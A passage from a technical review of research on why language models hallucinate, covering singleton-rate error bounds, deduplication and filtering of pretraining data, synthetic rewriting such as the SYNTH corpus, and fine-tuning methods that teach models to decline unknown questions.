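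A singleton fact (a "monofact" in Kalai and Vempala's paper) appears exactly once in the training data. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singleton facts divided by the number of training examples, N. It estimates how often a new example would contain a fact that is absent from the data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The estimate works because, if we remove one example at random, its fact is absent from the remaining examples only if it was a singleton, and the chance of that is the singleton rate.

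With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate then satisfies:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. If the singleton rate is 20% and each person has 364 wrong dates, the second term subtracts 0.55 percentage points, which leaves 19.45%. The third term is a margin for chance in a finite sample, and it is surprisingly large. The table assumes that δ is 0, and N counts examples that state a birthday, not tokens. The last column is the corresponding upper limit for a simple calibrated algorithm that memorises every date it has seen and guesses uniformly when it gives a date for anyone else.

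| Birthday examples (N) | Margin for chance (percentage points) | Lower bound for any model | Upper bound for the simple algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90.3 | none | 32.9% |
| 100,000 | 32.9 | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8 | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 10 million | 4.2 | 15.3% | 20.4% |
| 100 million | 1.5 | 18.0% | 20.1% |

The lower bound rises above zero only at about 327,000 examples. If the required certainty is 90% instead of 99%, the general formula in the proof by Kalai and colleagues lowers this threshold only to about 240,000. Errors may still be common with smaller datasets, for which the proof gives no positive lower bound.

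In this theory, the simple algorithm gets every singleton right and makes its errors on people absent from the data. A real model might also fail to memorise a date it has seen only once, so its error rate could be higher.

The theory explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since the training text mentions every capital many times. It is less able to explain why models have often invented references to books and articles. Real references usually appear in several places, such as an author's website and other people's citations, so the bound gives no reason to expect errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Singletons can therefore account for only some of the false statements that models make.

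### Why developers remove duplicates

Web text contains many duplicates. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word sentence appears more than 60,000 times in C4, a collection of web text. Over 1% of the unprompted output of models trained on such datasets was copied word for word from the training data. Removing duplicates made such copying about ten times less frequent and let models reach the same accuracy or better in fewer training steps. It also reduced the overlap between training and test data, which can inflate test scores.

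Developers now remove very similar documents as well as identical ones. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), which describes small models that run on users' own devices, reports removing exact copies first, then converting each document into a vector and removing documents whose vectors were very similar. In *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced FineWeb-Edu, a large web corpus, from 6.28 trillion tokens to 1.01 trillion by removing near-identical documents.

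Kalai and Vempala mention duplicate removal when they discuss how a fact could appear only once in a corpus that covers much of the web. For example, suppose 100 pages state birthdays. Twenty people appear on one page each, and 20 others each have an obituary that appears on four pages. The singleton rate is 20%. If a developer keeps only one copy of each obituary, 40 pages remain and the singleton rate is 100%.

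A model trained on the 40 pages wouldn't necessarily make five times as many errors, because it would have seen the same 40 birthdays and users would still ask the same questions. The singleton bound assumes independent examples. Four copies of one obituary aren't independent, so the original 20% was a poor estimate of how many birthdays were missing. If removing duplicates does harm, a likelier reason is that the model learns a date less well from one copy than from four.

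Some results from Wang and colleagues are consistent with that explanation. They trained the same model on several versions of FineWeb-Edu and tested it on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Its accuracy was 27.7% after they removed near-identical documents. When they also removed repeated passages within the remaining documents, keeping one copy of each, accuracy fell to 24.3%, although the average across their eight tests rose slightly. Accuracy was 28.1% with a third version, which kept extra copies of passages that were short or not very common. They did not report abstentions separately from wrong answers, so these figures measure what the model could recall but not how often it made a confident error.

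Wang and colleagues also counted repeated passages after removing near-identical documents. Lines that occurred only once made up 54% of the text, and sentences that occurred only once made up 43%. These figures do not give the singleton rate for facts, because a fact can recur in different words.

Some developers restore part of the repetition on purpose. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, kept one document from each group of near-copies and used the size of the group to decide which documents to repeat. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model, calls control over repetition the most important benefit of removing near-duplicates. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work by Hernandez and colleagues in which repeating a small fraction of the training data made models worse at predicting new text.

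### Repeating examples to reduce hallucination

Miao and Kearns (2025) directly tested the link between singletons and hallucination in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, then tried to weaken that link by repeating some examples. PNAS published the study in February 2026.

Their first experiments used bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The training data was a set of facts about films, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. To control the singleton rate, the researchers gave each fact a random number of copies from a Pareto distribution, in which the share of facts with more than x copies is about x^−γ. When γ is 1, about 10% of facts have more than ten copies, and when γ is 2, about 1% do. They then drew 10,000 training examples from the enlarged list.

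As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the predicted relationship, but the number of examples was fixed, so datasets with fewer singletons also tended to contain fewer different facts. Models trained on those datasets may have hallucinated less partly because they had fewer facts to learn.

Miao and Kearns next held the singleton rate fixed and gave some examples extra weight. In the bigram models, giving extra weight to about 6% of the examples halved the hallucination rate in some cases. They then fine-tuned four transformers, the type of network used in modern chatbots, on invented biographies with details such as birth date, college and employer. The best-known result comes from T5-Small, at a singleton rate of 28%. When the researchers repeated a random 5% of the biographies ten times for the last third of training,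 the hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%.

Their explanation is that repetition makes the model overconfident about the repeated examples. It then writes more of what it has learned well and fewer uncertain combinations, where true and false statements look alike. The theory subtracts miscalibration from the singleton rate to get a minimum hallucination rate, so deliberately increasing miscalibration this way permits a lower hallucination rate but does not guarantee one.

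Miao and Kearns report significantly less hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations. However, the significance test in their results section compares the spread of miscalibration across the model's probabilities before and after the repetition, so the test is better evidence that repetition changed those probabilities than that it reduced hallucination.

The drawbacks varied with the settings. At a singleton rate of about 27%, hallucination fell by up to 38%, miscalibration rose by up to 17%, and training took 1.5 times as much compute. Accuracy was also lower than with ordinary training. When T5-Small was prompted for a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed roughly level after the repetition began, while the accuracy of the model trained without repetition kept improving.

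The 40% reduction concerns free generation, where a model can avoid errors by writing about the people whose details it reproduces most accurately. It cannot do that when a user asks for Kalai's birthday. Accuracy on prompted questions is therefore more relevant to chatbot users. The study also did not measure hedges or abstentions, so it does not show whether repetition affects expressed uncertainty.

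The effect of repetition also depended on its timing, which raises further doubts about applying the method to larger models. Late repetition reduced hallucination in both T5 models but increased it in two GPT-2 models, which are closer in design to most current chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8–10%, and combining early and late repetition had little effect in any of the four models. All four have fewer than a billion parameters, and the researchers fine-tuned them on short, uniform biographies instead of pretraining them on varied web text. Heavy repetition might also make it harder for a model to learn general rules such as arithmetic, but the study did not test this. The results are a good reason to test different numbers of copies at scale, but developers cannot use them to decide how many copies to keep.

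### Correct guesses about unseen facts

Training that discourages guessing may also prevent correct guesses. The singleton bound assumes that no unseen answer is more plausible than another, but chemists can often predict which untested compounds are more likely to exist. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) extend Kalai and Vempala's framework to allow for this by adding a "frontier" of unseen statements that have a moderate chance of being true. If each has an even chance, a model that proposes such statements will produce, on average, one hallucination for every discovery.

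The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 3 12B, to propose materials with given properties and DNA sequence changes with given effects. They varied the singleton rate from 0% to 100% and counted a discovery when a model gave the exact recorded answer to a question outside its training data. Discoveries increased with the singleton rate in both fields. Hallucinations also increased with the singleton rate in tests of gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the same database release as its training data.

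The researchers defined a singleton more broadly than a fact that appears once. For materials, they counted chemical systems, which are sets of elements, so water and hydrogen peroxide belong to the same system. The results do not directly test the original bound. But the researchers did check whether variety could explain the increase in discoveries. When they held the numbers of examples and chemical systems fixed, gpt-oss-20b still made more discoveries as the singleton rate rose.

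They also repeated the whole training set. Unlike the selective repetition that Miao and Kearns used, this leaves each fact's share of the data unchanged. After three or five passes in the second stage of training, calibration error increased with the singleton rate, but the number of discoveries no longer did. Compared with a single pass, the extra passes produced more discoveries when singletons were rare and fewer when they were common.

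## Filtering and rewriting the pretraining text

Removing duplicates changes how often a fact appears in the training text. Developers also choose which web pages to include, and many now use another language model to rewrite some of them. Either choice could change how often expressions of doubt appear in the text, but researchers have mostly measured the effect on test scores.

### Selecting web pages

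Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports how many documents remained after each step of building a two-trillion-token English corpus from Common Crawl.

| Step | Documents left | Share kept at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting collection | 184.9 billion | – |
| Remove exact copies | 41.4 billion | 22.4% |
| Remove spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion | 94.5% |
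| Apply heuristic rules | 34.2 billion | 87.3% |
| Apply a quality model | 23.2 billion | 68% |

Heuristic rules check simple surface features of a page. One common rule rejects pages of 50 words or fewer, and another rejects pages with too few alphabetic characters. Li and colleagues found that such rules discarded useful pages full of formulas, so they dropped five rules, loosened three and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from this step. The usual rules would have kept only 32.6% of the documents.

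The quality model was trained to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 pages. It scores each page on writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and the pipeline discards pages that fall below the threshold on any one of these. Later steps remove near-duplicates and favour pages with high scores.

Other pipelines keep much less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied several filters separately to a random sample of Common Crawl. An English-language filter left 28.2% of the tokens. A repetition filter, which rejects pages with too many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases, left 45.3%. Rules modelled on the RefinedWeb corpus left 13%, and the full pipeline for another corpus, DCLM-Baseline, left 2.1%.

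The last of these pipelines ends with a quality classifier. In the usual method, as *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes it, developers train a classifier to tell a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages, rank all the pages by its score and keep the top fraction. "Quality" therefore means resemblance to the chosen examples. According to *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025), the examples for DCLM were mostly conversations with GPT-4. The filter for FineWeb-Edu instead predicts how Llama-3-70B would rate a page's educational value.

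### Possible effects on hedged text

A forum page containing only the question "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" and the reply "No idea, sorry" would fail even the loosened rule, which rejects pages of 25 words or fewer. A longer thread that never reached an answer might get a low score for completeness. But a fluent biography with the wrong date could pass every step, because none of them checks whether the writer's confidence is justified.

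But filters could also increase the share of hedged text. Scientific articles often hedge their claims, and a filter for educational value may favour them over advertisements that express no doubt.

A filter that ignores hedges could still change how many remain in the text by changing the mix of page types. Wettig and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as academic writing, tutorials and question-and-answer forums, and found that quality filters change the proportions of both. Reproducing FineWeb-Edu's proportions, without using its quality scores to pick individual pages, preserved up to 84% of its gain in test scores. If tutorials contain fewer hedges than academic papers, a filter that favours tutorials over papers will leave fewer hedges in the training text.

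Developers can also choose these proportions directly from benchmark results. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 small models on different mixtures, then searched for the mixture that would lead a model to assign the highest probability to the correct answers on two multiple-choice tests. "I don't know" is never the correct answer on these tests, so this method selects pretraining text using an answer-seeking objective.

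The web may contain few useful abstentions even before filtering. Someone who knows Kalai's birthday might post it, but someone who doesn't know it has little reason to say so. This seems likely, but it is inferred from people's incentives, not measured. The expressions of ignorance that do reach the training text may also be poor examples, as with the Classical Chinese minister who professes ignorance and then answers in detail.

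No published study appears to have counted hedges before and after filtering. The idea that quality filters make models express less doubt is therefore a conjecture, and the filters could instead make models express more.

Filtering may also matter less as computing power grows. Mohri and colleagues found that models of 330 million parameters or more, when trained for long enough, predicted new text better after training on the unfiltered sample than on any of five filtered versions. They estimate that the same could happen with a pool of 240 trillion tokens at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They mainly measured prediction loss and did not test whether the unfiltered text also improved how models express uncertainty.

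### Calibration under different filters

The closest available measurement is of internal uncertainty. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and reference material. They recorded each model's accuracy on 20 benchmarks and its confidence, the average probability it gave to its chosen answer. They then calculated what they call alignment, the correlation between accuracy and confidence across benchmarks.

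Replacing RefinedWeb with FineWeb-Edu had opposite effects on the smaller and larger models in natural language inference, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. The smaller model's accuracy rose by 5.0 percentage points and its alignment fell from 0.68 to −0.12, while the larger model's accuracy fell by 4.4 points and its alignment rose by 0.16. On science questions, accuracy rose by 2.1 and 2.5 points in the two models, and alignment got slightly worse.

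Fan and colleagues conclude that strict educational filtering can preserve accuracy while harming calibration. The evidence is weak because the language inference category contains only four benchmarks, and chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.68 with so few points.

Alignment also differs from calibration, since a model that was 30 points too confident on every benchmark would have a perfect correlation of 1. And because the measure uses averages, a model could score high by being more confident on easy benchmarks than on hard ones, even if it were no more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones within each benchmark. The experiment gives developers a reason to test calibration when they change filters, especially at more than one model size, but it does not establish which filter is better.

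### Rewriting and lost qualifiers

Rewriting can change expressed uncertainty more directly than filtering, because a language model chooses the new words. *It's All Training* (2026) says that many recent major models rely on some form of rewriting. The paper cites earlier work in which models memorised the content of web pages better from rewritten versions than from word-for-word repetition.

One kind of rewriting turns documents into questions and answers. A model takes a passage, such as a sentence that gives Ada Lovelace's birthday as 10 December 1815, and writes a question that the passage answers, followed by the answer. Because every question comes from a passage that answers it, a corpus built this way contains thousands of questions about birthdays, all with confident answers. A model trained on it therefore gets no examples of how to respond when the answer is missing.

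Rewriting can also remove qualifiers from the source. Suppose a study found that a drug reduced pain in 40 adults with arthritis. A rewrite that simplifies this to "The drug reduces pain" extends the claim to people the study did not include. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most models generalised more broadly than the originals, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26–73% of cases, and the newer models in the study tended to do worse than the older ones.

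All ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the study tested summaries written for readers, not training text. It also examined the scope of claims, which is related to hedging but distinct from it. For example, "The drug probably reduces pain" keeps a hedge but doesn't specify which patients were studied. Still, if rewriting models make similar changes, a model trained on their output would learn the broader claims as plain facts. Instructions alone may not prevent this, since asking for accuracy helped little in the study.

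The size of the rewriting model could matter too. *It's All Training* cites a finding that, for a fixed amount of compute, making the rewriting model larger than about 3 billion parameters brings diminishing returns. This gives developers a reason to use small models, which may be worse at preserving careful wording. Researchers could test this by counting qualifiers in the same documents before and after rewriting, then training a model on each version.

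### The SYNTH corpus

*It's All Training*, by researchers at the company PleIAs and several European universities, describes an attempt to build doubt into the rewritten text. Its corpus, SYNTH, contains almost 80 billion tokens that language models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, plus some recipes and other documents. Models trained on SYNTH receive no separate fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so the corpus is the only place they can learn to abstain from answering.

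A question-writing model produces about 100 questions for each passage from these "seed" articles. For each question, it receives a randomly chosen type of result, which is positive 80% of the time, negative 10%, absurd 5% and ambiguous 5%. The last three types call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, so about 20% of the questions do not lead to a confident answer. The researchers included these three types because they expected a model trained without them to learn to answer everything.

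A second model receives the question, the passage and a similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, then writes a chain of reasoning and an answer. In the reasoning, special symbols mark individual claims as certain or uncertain, and simulated figures give the model's uncertainty at particular steps. The symbols do not reflect the knowledge of the model later trained on SYNTH, because that model must answer from memory, while the second model has the passage in its input.

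The trained models still learned to use the symbols somewhat informatively. The researchers asked the models about Wikipedia subjects and had another model split each answer into claims and check them against the article. They compared answers that followed mostly "certain" reasoning with those that followed mostly "uncertain" reasoning.

| Model size | Claims supported after "certain" reasoning | Claims supported after "uncertain" reasoning |
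|---|---|---|
| 56 million parameters | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion (1 billion used per token) | 50% | 41% |

The three larger models also made 15–20% fewer claims after uncertain reasoning. But the symbols are a rough guide at best. Even when the largest model marked most of its reasoning as "certain", half of its claims had no support in the article. Someone who saw only the final answer might notice that it was shorter without realising that the model had marked its reasoning as uncertain.

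### Abstention outside the seed articles

The researchers asked the 13-billion-parameter model "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles and 600 from other Wikipedia articles. They matched the two groups on page views and on the proportion of subjects who were people. For comparison, they asked the same questions of OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct, a model trained on web text. Precision here is the number of claims the article supports, divided by the number it supports or contradicts.

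| Model | Subjects | Abstention | Precision on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SYNTH, 13 billion | In the seed articles | 20% | 82% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | Outside the seed articles | 67% | 62% |
| SYNTH, 13 billion | Outside, and title never appears in SYNTH | 74% | 55% |
| OLMoE | In the seed articles | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Outside the seed articles | 7% | 81% |
| OLMoE | Outside, and title never appears in SYNTH | 12% | 78% |

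The rise to 67% is good evidence that the SYNTH model's abstentions depended on how familiar the subject was, because a model that had only learned to decline one question in five would have abstained about 20% of the time on both groups. The SYNTH model may have declined some questions about seed subjects that it could have answered, but it had seen less than one full pass of SYNTH and may not have learned every article.

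The fall in precision shows that the model did not abstain often enough. Its 199 attempted answers about outside subjects contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones. Another 1,944 claims were neither supported nor contradicted, so the 62% precision covers fewer than half of its claims. Some of the remaining claims may also be false.

The difference between the 67% and OLMoE's 7% does not establish that SYNTH's refusals and hedges caused it. OLMoE had trained on about 5.1 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times as many as the SYNTH model, and its web text probably covered many of the outside subjects. Its precision of 81% on them suggests that it could often give correct information. Checking that a title never appears in SYNTH does not solve this problem, because the title could still be common in OLMoE's training text. OLMoE also has a different architecture and was separately trained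 to follow instructions.

Abstention rates also don't show how much correct and incorrect information each model gave its users. Averaged over all 600 outside subjects, the SYNTH model's attempted answers contained 1.6 supported and 1.0 contradicted claims per subject, compared with 17.6 and 4.1 for OLMoE's. The SYNTH model made about a quarter as many errors, but it also provided less than a tenth as much correct information.

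The researchers never varied the 20% share, so its contribution is unknown. They trained 600-million-parameter models on two other corpora, and another on SYNTH without the reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 42.6% to 33.5%. But this removed all of the reasoning, not only the certainty symbols, and left the refusals and hedges in the answers. The researchers reported only the share of correct answers, so it is unclear whether the model without reasoning abstained less. A more direct experiment would train the same model on versions of SYNTH with, say, 0%, 5% and 20% of these questions and compare abstention on familiar and unfamiliar subjects.

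### Adding abstentions to pretraining data

SYNTH does not necessarily contradict the argument by Kalai and colleagues that pretrained models will make errors even if their training text includes "I don't know". In their proof, each question has its own probability of being answered in the training text, which otherwise says "I don't know". The singleton rate is the number of facts that appear once, not counting abstentions, divided by the total number of examples, including abstentions.

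Suppose a corpus has 100 million examples that state a birthday, and 20 million of them are singletons, for a singleton rate of 20%. If a developer adds 100 million examples of "I don't know", spread over the same people in the same proportions, the singleton rate falls to 10% and the minimum error rate falls by about half. But a model that predicts this text well will say "I don't know" about half the time, even when asked for Einstein's birthday, which it has seen many times. The added abstentions reduce errors only by making the model answer fewer questions. Ignoring the proof's small correction terms, at least 20% of the answers it does give will still be wrong.

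Abstentions could help more if they were concentrated on facts that the model doesn't know. If the training text contained answers only about famous people and "I don't know" for everyone else, there might be almost no singletons, and the proof's minimum error rate would be close to zero. The proof shows that abstentions in the training text do not guarantee fewer wrong answers among those the model gives, but it does not show that well-placed abstentions would fail.

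Placing "I don't know" well is hard with web text, because the phrase reflects what the writer knew rather than what the model will learn. SYNTH's developers had an advantage because they chose every article that supplied the facts. But the model that wrote their questions chose which ones to decline without testing what the trained model had learned.

The SYNTH results are compatible with the proof. The model still made many errors outside the seed articles, but the proof assumes that test questions come from the same distribution as the training text, so it yields no specific prediction for those subjects. The results add an example of a model that abstains much more on unfamiliar subjects without separate fine-tuning. They do not show that the added refusals and hedges caused this, or that adding the same share to a web corpus would have a similar effect.

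An older method places abstentions according to the model's own predictions. *I Don't Know* (2024) added a special "I don't know" token to a model's vocabulary and continued pretraining with an objective that moved some of the probability the model gave to wrong next tokens onto the special token. Factual precision rose considerably, while recall of facts the model had already learned fell slightly. Because this method changes how training treats errors and doesn't add written abstentions to the text, its success is not evidence that written abstentions would work.

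Later training might also undo what a model learns about abstention in pretraining. The SYNTH models had no later stages, so they provide no evidence on whether it would last. Fan and colleagues found that the data mixture's effect on average confidence carried over to fine-tuned models less reliably at the larger size. The average correlation between confidence before and after fine-tuning was about 0.7 at 240 million parameters and 0.4 at 1 billion. They studied internal confidence in models far smaller than current chatbots, but their result is a reason for developers to measure abstention again after fine-tuning.

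## Fine-tuning examples that teach a model to answer or to decline

Supervised fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, but it strongly influences when a chatbot answers, how much detail it gives and how confident it sounds. Suppose the fine-tuning data includes the question "When is Adam Kalai's birthday?" with the correct date as the answer. If the model did not learn the date in pretraining, it may memorise it after enough repetition, but it may also learn to answer birthday questions with a date even when it doesn't know the person's birthday.

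### Learning to guess

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this idea on Llama 2 7B. They proposed that a model that cannot fit each unfamiliar answer separately can still reduce its loss by learning a single "blind guess" for all of them:

P_guess = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar examples, sᵢ is the answer in example i, and L is the loss. With the usual fine-tuning loss, the best guess gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the unfamiliar examples. The best guess is therefore a distribution over dates if the answers in those examples are all dates, and "I don't know" if that is the answer in all of them.

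To check this, the researchers fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions, with B as the answer to half of the unfamiliar ones and C as the answer to the other half. The less familiar a new question was, the closer the model's probabilities came to 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer. A model fine-tuned with the unfamiliar questions' answers split evenly among all four letters moved towards 25% for each.

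Kang and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on three sets of examples from TriviaQA, a collection of general knowledge questions. The model trained on correct answers to every question gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions, the model instead declined more often as questions became less familiar. The third set contained just as many "I don't know" answers but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and the resulting model declined familiar and unfamiliar questions at similar rates. The difference between the last two models therefore came from which questions were paired with "I don't know". They found a similar pattern when they trained with rewards instead of example answers.

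Fine-tuning on unknown facts can also make a model worse at questions it could already answer. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first collected 170 answers to each question from the base model, using ten prompts. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

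The researchers varied the share of unknown facts in the training set while keeping its size fixed. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on new questions closely followed a simple formula:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k and u are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, each divided by the total number of examples. If half the examples are unknown, learning all the unknown ones lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points. Accuracy also fell on types of question absent from the training set.

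Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data, instead of 50, avoided most of the damage, because by then the model had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples also worked. Accuracy was highest, at 43.6%, after training on facts that the base model got right only some of the time, compared with 40.5% for facts it always got right. The study covered only one model. It had to answer every question, so lower accuracy meant more wrong answers.

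### Losing facts the model already knew

Models fine-tuned on facts they don't know can also start to get known facts wrong, which blind guessing doesn't explain. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, attribute these errors to forgetting. They fine-tuned small open models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, then tested them on other facts the models had known beforehand. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, accuracy on this test peaked at 93% and fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. Accuracy stayed level when the training set contained only known facts.

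To find the cause, the researchers taught a model facts that assigned fictional places to real countries. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model trained on a million facts about places with realistic names, its accuracy on real places was 39 points below its peak. With codes, accuracy never dropped by more than 4 points. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 facts, names that mixed realistic parts with code caused intermediate losses.

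Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as an associative memory, in which the internal representation of a name (its key) retrieves an answer. When the model learns a fact about a new name, the score of each possible answer for an existing name changes by approximately:

change = (push from the new answer) × (overlap between the two keys)

Bergadena's key overlaps with Milan's, so teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece. Teaching it that a code is in Greece has little effect on Milan, because the code's key overlaps much less with Milan's.

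The researchers think this result is hard to explain if models simply learn to answer whether or not they know, because training on either realistic names or codes taught the model to answer. The result is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't rule out learned guessing as a cause of other errors. Kaplan and colleagues counted only errors on facts the model had previously known, whereas Kang and colleagues also studied questions the model had never been able to answer. The same training run could cause both forgetting and guessing. A habit of guessing might also spread more easily between similar names, which could explain part of the result.

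The paper's main remedy is self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then continues training with a penalty for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Updating only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, kept accuracy on the known facts at 93%, but the model learned almost none of the new ones. Both methods also reduced forgetting on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction dataset.

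Neither method teaches a model to decline. A model that remembered everything it learned in pretraining could still invent a birthday for Kalai.

### Marking the questions a model cannot answer

Removing unknown examples protects existing knowledge but also removes the questions on which a model could learn to say "I don't know". Gekhman and colleagues therefore kept those questions and changed their answers to "I don't know". The table shows the results, as percentages of all test questions, for a training set in which half the facts were unknown.

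| Answers to unknown examples | Passes through the data | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 5–10 | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | 50 | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

With early stopping, relabelling removed about 60% of the wrong answers and about one in six of the right ones.

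In *R-Tuning*, an earlier method, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had the base model answer each training question once. They kept the correct answer in every example and added "I am sure" if the model had been right or "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The model therefore still trained on facts it had not known, each followed by an expression of doubt.

R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's average precision, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, from 52% to 69% on the subjects covered in training from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many subjects. On subjects and topics outside the training set, it did better than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons. Later papers also use the name "R-Tuning" for versions that replace the answer with "I don't know", so their comparisons do not always test the original method.

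One attempt is a weak test of what a model knows, because the model may guess correctly or slip on a fact that it usually gets right. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that has the base model, Llama 3.2 3B, answer each question five times and gives the example a training weight based on KS, the share of right answers:

weight = (5 × KS + 1) / 6

Examples that the model always gets right have full weight. Those it never gets right have one-sixth of that weight and a special "I don't know" token after the answer. Users of the trained model can treat this token as a warning or suppress it.

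The table compares this method with a version of R-Tuning that uses the same token. The last column follows from the published accuracy and precision figures.

| Question set | Method | Right answers marked "I don't know" | Wrong answers marked "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general) | R-Tuning | 50% | 90% |
| HaluEval (general) | Knowledge weighting | 11% | 56% |
| MedQA (medical) | R-Tuning | 75% | 90% |
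| MedQA (medical) | Knowledge weighting | 22% | 51% |
| SciQ (science) | R-Tuning | 44% | 74% |
| SciQ (science) | Knowledge weighting | 4% | 22% |

Knowledge weighting marked far fewer right answers, but it also missed many more errors, leaving 78% of the wrong answers on SciQ unmarked. Part of its apparent advantage therefore comes from marking fewer answers of every kind. The gain is clearer on MedQA, where R-Tuning marked most answers whether they were right or wrong. When the researchers kept the new labels but weighted every example equally, the model marked 42% of its right MedQA answers, so the weights helped in addition to the more careful labels.

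### Rewriting answers to fit what a model knows

A typical chatbot reply contains many facts, and the base model may have learned only some of them. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore tested the base model on each claim separately. In their method, Recall Rewrite, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) splits an example answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one. The base model answers each question twice, and GPT-5 mini classifies each answer as supporting the claim, contradicting it or unrelated to it.

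A claim counts as known if, across its five questions, at least two answers support it and no more than two contradict it. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the example without the unknown claims. If too little is left to answer the request, it can write a refusal instead. An example answer about Kalai might keep a sentence about machine learning research and omit the birthday.

The researchers applied this to 3,468 examples from OpenAssistant, a set of conversations written by volunteers. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. They fine-tuned Qwen 3 4B on the rewritten answers and asked it for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the original answers and on three other modified versions. The counts of unsupported claims below are calculated from the published percentages.

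| Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Written by the base model | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Written by the base model, then checked against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% |
| Original, without claims the base model finds improbable | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
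| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Recall Rewrite halved the total number of supported claims and removed nearly 80% of the unsupported ones. The biographies that the model wrote had about ten supported claims each, the same as with the original training answers, while unsupported claims fell from about 18 to 8 per biography. But most refusals were for people about whom the ordinary model had made things up, so some of the improvement in the remaining biographies comes from skipping the hardest subjects.

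The study also reports that FActScore, a common factuality score, rose from 34% to 76%. The counts of supported and unsupported claims are more informative, because FActScore treats every refusal as fully supported and a model that refused all 500 requests would get 100%.

Removing improbable claims from the fine-tuning examples cut unsupported claims by about a third, with almost no loss of supported ones. This may be the better choice for a developer who mainly wants fewer errors without losing information, though a model trained this way almost never declines to answer.

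In a further experiment, Becker and colleagues tested whether the unknown claims were responsible. They kept the same prompts, including 302 examples with refusals, and changed only the share of factual claims in the other answers that were known.

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Share of biography claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

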